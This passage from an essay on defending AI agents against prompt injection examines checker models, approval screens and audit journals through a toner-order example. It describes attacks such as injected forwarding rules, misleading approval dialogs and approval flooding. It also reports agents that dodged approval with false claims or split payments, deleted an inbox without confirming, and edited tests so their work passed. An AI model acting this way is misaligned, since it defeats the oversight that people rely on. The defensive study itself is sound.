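Google uses a similar design for the agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the checker the User Alignment Critic. The planner reads web pages and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to a shopping cart. The critic, a separate model built with Gemini, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that approving or rejecting one action is a simpler job.

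If the critic rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user. A variant of the critic also checks that a new website is relevant before the agent may visit it. If a planner were hijacked while comparing toner prices, it would then have trouble opening the user's bank account, even if the user were logged in.

The design hasn't changed much since. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again describes a critic that examines only an action's metadata, backed by limits on websites and human approval for important steps. Neither post gives an error rate, so nobody outside Google can tell how often the critic lets a bad action through or blocks a good one. The posts also don't define "metadata". A critic that sees only "submit order" can judge much less than one that also sees the supplier, the price and the delivery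 address.

### Rules that the user never stated

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three deployed checkers on 128 operations tasks from AmPermBench, a benchmark of often ambiguous requests. The tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. The corresponding rates were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Alibaba's Qwen Code. There was no clear statistical evidence that any of the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart.

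These figures are much worse than Anthropic's 17%, mostly because the benchmark applies rules that the user never mentioned. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Calling these the checker's mistakes is a little harsh, although a careful person might have asked whose files to delete.

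Stronger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to reduce Claude Code's misses from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because it refused every second-stage question and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. More context alone didn't help either. On one test given to nine models, the miss rate was 58% with the usual information and 62% when the models could also read tool results.

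Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the original ones because the checkers' decisions can vary between runs. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13 in the first run, 10 in another and 16 in this one.

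Clear rules also made extra context useful, because a checker can use the fact that a file belongs to someone else only if it knows that other people's files are off limits. In the common test, the miss rate fell from 58% to 9% with the added sentence, to 2% when the models could also read tool results, and to 1% when they had current facts about each object, such as its owner.

The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, but real users would have to think of the rules themselves. The clearer requests also helped the planners, and none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action when they repeated all 128 tasks. All the misses in the study came from cooperative agents doing ordinary work, so they don't show how well the checkers resist an attacker.

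### Whether to show the planner's stated intent

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, used 96 requests from the same benchmark to test the effect of giving the reviewer the planner's declared intent. A strong model, GPT-6.1 Terra, planned the work, and a smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash, reviewed each command. One version of the reviewer received only the user's messages, the steps already taken and the command. The other also received the planner's goal and a quotation from the user meant to authorise the step. Code confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and the reviewer was told that a genuine quotation might not authorise the command.

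The researchers ran the requests as written and again with a sentence explaining an obscure term for the part of the system that the user meant. The table counts runs out of 96, and a run can be both unauthorised and incomplete:

| Requests | Reviewer sees the intent? | Unauthorised action | Work left incomplete | All work done safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 10 | 76 | 10 |
| Original | Yes | 2 | 87 | 7 |
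| Clarified | No | 25 | 39 | 32 |
| Clarified | Yes | 18 | 59 | 19 |

On the original requests, the reviewer that saw the intent allowed fewer unauthorised actions, but the agent also did less, changing something in only 9 runs compared with 20 under the other reviewer. The quotation check may also have contributed, because only one version had it. On the clarified requests, the gap between 18 and 25 was no longer statistically clear. If the two reviewers were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 14% of the time. The drop in safe completions, from 32 to 19, was clearer.

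Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of the 96 original runs when the planner was asked to declare its intent but nobody read the declaration. There were 15 when the planner worked alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The planner often ignored the instruction to declare its intent.

Wang and colleagues also tested the design their paper is named after. The planner has no tools and submits a short "contract" stating its goal, and the smaller model writes the command. This helps when the planner mixes requested and unrequested work, such as the toner order and the forwarding rule. If both are in one command, a reviewer can only accept or refuse the whole command, while a model that writes its own commands can place the order and leave out the rule. In tests where the planner added an unrequested task, the contract design completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with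 16 for the reviewer that saw the intent. Neither carried out the extra task.

Contracts didn't prevent mistakes about which objects to change, and these mistakes led to unauthorised actions in 10 of the original runs and 29 of the clarified ones. Contracts were also slow, taking a median of 179 seconds per original request, compared with 25 for the planner alone.

On the clarified requests, every unauthorised action happened when the user referred to a group of objects, such as "my stale jobs" in a range of tickets, and none happened when the user gave an exact ID. The planner looked at the system, decided which jobs the phrase covered and listed them. The checker could see the phrase and the list, but not the jobs' owners or ages, so it could not tell a wrong list from a right one, even when the user's words were quoted accurately. Telling the smaller model to decline whenever it was unsure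 made no difference (30 unauthorised runs instead of 29), because it had no reason to doubt a precise contract that quoted the user accurately.

To do better, the checker would need to look up who owns each job, preferably through a source the planner can't alter. Even that lookup wouldn't show what the user meant by "stale".

Wang and colleagues tested only cooperative planners in this experiment. A hijacked planner would state whatever intent would get its action approved, so the small benefit on the original requests might disappear or become a weakness.

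### Rewriting untrusted text before using it

Some checkers make use of outside content but first try to remove its power to give orders. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, focus on attackers who supply the agent's tools and so control their descriptions and error messages. VIGIL handles a request in four main steps:

1. A model derives limits from the user's request alone.
2. Another rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, without commands or urgency.
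3. The agent proposes several possible ways forward.
4. A checking model rejects any that break the limits or aren't needed for the request. The agent acts only on one that passes.

In 959 tests, VIGIL reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 8% with Qwen3-max and from 59% to 12% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the checking model, the rate with Qwen3-max was 45%, so rewriting the text alone was not enough. The checks also reduced task completion when there was no attack, from 80% to 74% for Qwen3-max and from 65% to 41% for Gemini.

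VIGIL was weakest against tool descriptions that contained no instructions and only claimed better features, such as one for an "enhanced" file reader. These attacks still succeeded 24% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38% with Gemini. They resemble the steered choice, because the attacker makes one option look better and leaves the decision to the agent.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks what caused the planner to propose an action. It runs the planner again with the same request and history of actions, but with outside text rewritten to weaken its commands. For example, an instruction to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending one. If the planner no longer calls the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the planner calls the same tool with different arguments, another model decides whether the original call still fits the request.

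AttriGuard stopped every attack in its fixed AgentDojo tests, and most models still did ordinary tasks nearly as well. Agents using it took about three times as long as agents with no defence. The researchers left out tasks in which the user hands a decision over to outside content, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker can edit. In those cases the user's request authorises the agent to follow the attacker's text, so weakening the commands in that text won't reveal the attack.

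As He and colleagues found, defences based on language models generally stop fewer attacks once the attacker knows how they work and adapts, and some that look perfect in fixed tests fail most of the time against such an attacker.

### The toner order before a second model

None of these studies used the toner order, but their designs suggest how a reasonably capable checker would handle it:

| Attack | Checker sees the request and the action | Checker also has the company's records | Checker also reads the suppliers' pages |
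|---|---|---|---|
| Extra action | Probably blocks it | Probably blocks it | May accept the page's claim that forwarding is required |
| Altered argument | Can't tell whether the address is the office's | Blocks it if the records contain the address | May accept a false claim that the address is out of date |
| Steered choice | Can't tell that $390 isn't the cheapest price | Still can't tell | Could find the $210 offer, but also the claim that it is discontinued |

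A checker model can judge the mail-forwarding rule with very little information. Its main advantage over code is that it can reject the rule without anyone having written a check specifically for mail. It will still miss some cases, particularly if the worker's messages include something that sounds like permission.

If the company's records contain the office's address, ordinary code can compare it with the address on the order more reliably than a model can. A model is more useful when the worker writes "send it to wherever Priya is working this week" and the checker has to match a calendar entry with an address. But in that case, an attacker who can edit the calendar could choose the address.

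AttriGuard would probably block the forwarding rule too, since the planner would be unlikely to propose it once the page was no longer worded as a command. The false claim that the $210 toner is discontinued would probably remain after the rewriting, because it is worded as a fact and AttriGuard tries to preserve facts. The planner would then choose the $390 toner in both runs, and AttriGuard would treat the matching calls as evidence that the user's request had caused the purchase.

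A checker without the suppliers' prices could refuse any order that it can't confirm is the cheapest. This would stop the $390 purchase, but also the honest $210 one, because the checker has no more evidence that $210 is the lowest price than that $390 is.

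## Showing people what is about to happen and why

The worker who ordered the toner knows things that a second model can't work out, such as whether the office has moved or whether anyone wanted its mail forwarded. Many agents therefore pause before an important action and ask the user to approve it. This protects the user only if the approval screen appears before every important action, accurately describes what the executor will do, and is read by the user.

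### What an approval screen should contain

A useful screen has four parts:

- **The exact action**: the operation and its details, which the executor reads from the call it is about to run.
- **The part of the request it serves**: the user's own words, copied from the program's record.
- **The sources that influenced it**: where each value came from, and what outside content the planner had read.
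- **What cannot be undone**: the effects that will remain if the user later regrets the decision.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives similar advice, and adds that the screen should show when evidence is missing. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only if the screen shows what went into the file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing an action's consequences and whether the user can reverse them.

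The list of sources will usually be too long, because a program can record which pages the planner read before it proposed an action but can't determine which sentence changed the planner's choice.

### Three screens for the toner order

If the planner proposes the forwarding rule, the executor could show this:

```
CREATE A MAIL RULE

Action:        Forward all incoming mail to billing@tonerclub.example
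Your request:  "reorder toner from the cheapest approved supplier,
               up to $400"
Part served:   None found
Sources:       Address: a customer review on supplier A's site
Undo:          You can delete the rule, but you can't recall
               mail it has already forwarded

[ Deny ]   [ Approve ]
```

A careful reader has three reasons to refuse. The worker asked for toner, the address belongs to a stranger, and the address came from a customer review.

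For the altered argument, the screen would look more ordinary:

```
PLACE AN ORDER

Action:        Buy 1 toner cartridge from supplier A for $210
               Deliver to Unit 9, 48 Dock Road
Your request:  "reorder toner from the cheapest approved supplier,
               up to $400"
Part served:   "reorder toner"
Sources:       Price: supplier A's product page
               Address: a customer review on supplier A's site
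Undo:          You can cancel until the supplier ships the order

[ Deny ]   [ Approve ]
```

The worker could notice that the office isn't on Dock Road. But someone who orders for a dozen branches might not know every address, so seeing where the address came from would help them more.

The steered choice needs an extra line:

```
PLACE AN ORDER

Action:        Buy 1 toner cartridge from supplier B for $390
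               Deliver to the office, 12 Mill Street
Your request:  "reorder toner from the cheapest approved supplier,
               up to $400"
Part served:   "reorder toner"
Unconfirmed:   "cheapest"
Sources:       Price: supplier B's product page
               Address: company records
Also read:     Supplier A's product page, price $210
               A customer review on supplier A's site
Undo:          You can cancel until the supplier ships the order

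[ Deny ]   [ Approve ]
```

Here the worker could notice the $210 price and ask why the agent passed it over, but only because ordinary code saved the rejected offer's price. The worker still can't tell from the screen whether supplier A has discontinued its toner, and would have to check with the supplier to save $180.

The "Part served" line is the hardest to produce. Code can compare the operation with limits that the program took from the request at the start. If a model makes the comparison instead, it may be wrong, so the screen should always include the whole request.

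### Who writes the text

The planner's declared intent can be the same for all three attacks. If the screen repeats that intent, the worker approves the description and the executor does something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if the person can see what the agent is doing without relying on the agent.

Irshad and colleagues discuss a family of attacks called "Lies-in-the-Loop", in which an attacker gets misleading text into the approval dialog or pushes the dangerous part out of view. Their defence has the executor read the recipient, amount and destination from the web form it is about to submit and display them in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't change. The executor also marks any recipient or amount that the user never mentioned.

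They tested this on 24 scenarios, including a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers money to the attacker. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step and 72% with an ordinary dialog based on the button's label, so that dialog gave almost no protection. No attacks succeeded with their card, but that result is less impressive because the approver was a program that refused every action marked as high risk. The card's rules count any amount the user didn't name as high risk, so the honest $210 toner order would get the same warning as the $390 one, and the simulated approver would refuse both.

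Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested a similar card with 15 language models as the approvers. In one case, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the hijacked agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when shown only the agent's description and refused it when shown a card built from the actual call. Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the time with the description and 98% with the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%.

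The planner's own explanation is a risk even on an accurate card. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a person who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks on that person succeeded 54% of the time when the card included the explanation and 5% when it didn't. The 15 models decided about equally well with or without the explanation.

People also do better with more facts, though not as well as those models. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

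| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they were probably more alert than people at work, who rarely see an attack.

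### Who decides when to ask

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm was only text in a prompt, and no other component enforced it.

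Jiang and colleagues note the same gap in their draft on intent security, writing that human approval "may be agent-triggered rather than enforced by the receiver". If the planner has to call a tool to ask the user for approval, a hijacked planner can skip the call. The executor therefore has to block certain actions until it has a valid approval, whatever the planner proposes.

The planner's claims shouldn't affect that decision either. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, the agent falsely claimed that the user had asked it to save something to memory, and this was enough to avoid an approval request. In another, the agent split a payment into pieces each too small to need approval. This worked every time until the researchers added a limit on the total over a period.

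A hijacked planner can also send so many approval requests that the user eventually approves one without reading it. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven agent frameworks and found that none limited the number of requests within a run. In five of them, a single model response created 20 pending approvals. Against a simulated person who sometimes misses details, flooding always succeeded without limits and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them.

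### Approving by habit

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they give plans more thought.

Anthropic's experiment comparing people with auto mode provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have cared less about the damage because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session.

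According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains.

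Yan studied people outside the software industry, who saw plain descriptions instead of commands. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Their decisions depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user can be glad that the assistant made a call without being asked.

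People are much worse at noticing that an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs, with agents the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because they made it look more transparent. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and are quick to check. A link to the $210 offer on the approval screen would meet both conditions, whereas a general notice that web pages may be unreliable would give the worker nothing to check.

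### Comparing stated reasons with observed effects

A person who reviews an agent's work afterwards may also want to know why the agent took each step. In November 2026, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, described a coding agent that must declare a type and a reason for every shell command. There are seven types. Three are read-only: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The others are setting up, making a lasting change, reverting a change and cleaning up. The program that runs the agent then does the following:

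1. It rejects the command if the type is missing or invalid, or if the reason is shorter than 20 characters.
2. It runs the command in a sandbox with no network access.
3. It compares the files before and after.
4. It compares those changes with the declared type. If a "read-only" command changed a file, the declaration was false.
5. It writes the declaration, the effects and any problems to a journal that the model can't edit.

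The researchers gave two open-weight models 206 programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Some agents changed the tests, and others wrote code that returned the wrong answer the tests required. Agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The journal exposed 44 of these cases (90%), and in all 44 the agent disclosed the cheating in a stated reason. For example, one agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values so that the tests would pass.

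Comparing declarations with observed effects contributed almost nothing to that result, catching a false declaration in only 3 of the 44 runs. In those 3 runs, the agent edited the test file with a shell command it had declared read-only or a revert. The comparison caught so few partly because the agents mostly edited code with file tools, which require a reason but no declared type.

Two people judged whether the stated reasons disclosed the cheating, but only in runs that the researchers had already identified as cheating, so the 90% also doesn't measure how often reviewers would detect it. The study doesn't show how many of these runs a reviewer would find among all 400, or how many honest runs would look suspicious. The models also had no attacker telling them to hide anything. A hijacked planner could give "completing the supplier's registration" as its reason for the forwarding rule.

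If someone adapted EPISTEME for office tools, it could catch a planner that declared the forwarding rule as collecting information. It would find no contradiction if the planner declared the rule as a lasting change, because that would be true. Both bad toner orders would also match a declaration of lasting change.

### Records before and after an action

EPISTEME has a stricter mode that can refuse a command before it runs, for instance if the agent declares the command read-only but the command's text contains an editing operation. The experiment didn't use this mode. A contradiction between the agent's declaration and the command's actual effects appears only after the command has run. The program can then stop the agent or restore the files, but it can't prevent the change.

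The same division applies to any record. Before an action, the executor can use the recorded request, the approval and the source of each value as grounds for refusal. Afterwards, the record helps people work out what happened and repair the damage:

| Attack | What the record could help the office do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Extra action | Delete the rule, find out which messages it forwarded and change any exposed passwords |
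| Altered argument | Cancel the order before it ships, or show where the false address came from |
| Steered choice | Return the toner, or show that the $210 offer was available |

For the last of these, the log has to include a copy of supplier A's page, because the page may change before anyone investigates. None of these repairs is complete, since the attacker may already have read the mail or collected the toner.

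An audit record should also distinguish a bad approval from a missing one. Irshad and colleagues log each action's details, any warnings, whether the user saw the card, whether the user approved it and whether the action ran. If the mail rule ran without a card, the office needs to fix the executor. If the worker saw the card and approved it, the office should look at the screen's design and at how many other cards the worker saw that day. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that a broken limit and a missing check may call for different responses.

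In a dispute, the office may have to prove to someone else what the worker approved. Kodathala and colleagues reviewed ten agent frameworks and found none that produced a signed approval an outsider could verify. In their own system, the user's phone signs a digest of the exact action. The signing hardware doesn't display what it signs, so the proof depends on the approval page having shown the action accurately. The signature also can't prove that the user read the page.

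### Fewer approvals or asking every time

Yan's study provides the best evidence for asking every time. One group decided on each action separately, while another set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, while the other group blocked 59.6%. Participants in the rules group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Their rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

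The result is less clear than it looks, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. The whole session also had only 18 actions, while an office worker may face hundreds of prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of approving each action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can't easily inspect or control.

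Fewer approval prompts may be safer because reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. In a similar simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the agent never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The small difference between the last two depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire. With fewer prompts, most successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval.

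The timing of confirmation requests matters as well as their number. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made ordinary mistakes. In some tasks they were asked to confirm only at the end, while other tasks added checks at points chosen to minimise the expected total time. People finished 13.54% faster with the added checks, and 81% preferred them. The study involved no attackers, but an early check can also stop an attack before the agent does something irreversible.

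Fewer approval prompts are therefore safer only if the executor restricts the actions that no longer need approval. For the toner order, the office could forbid the agent from creating mail rules but let it look up prices freely. The executor would ask for approval once, just before payment, and show the delivery address and both suppliers' prices.
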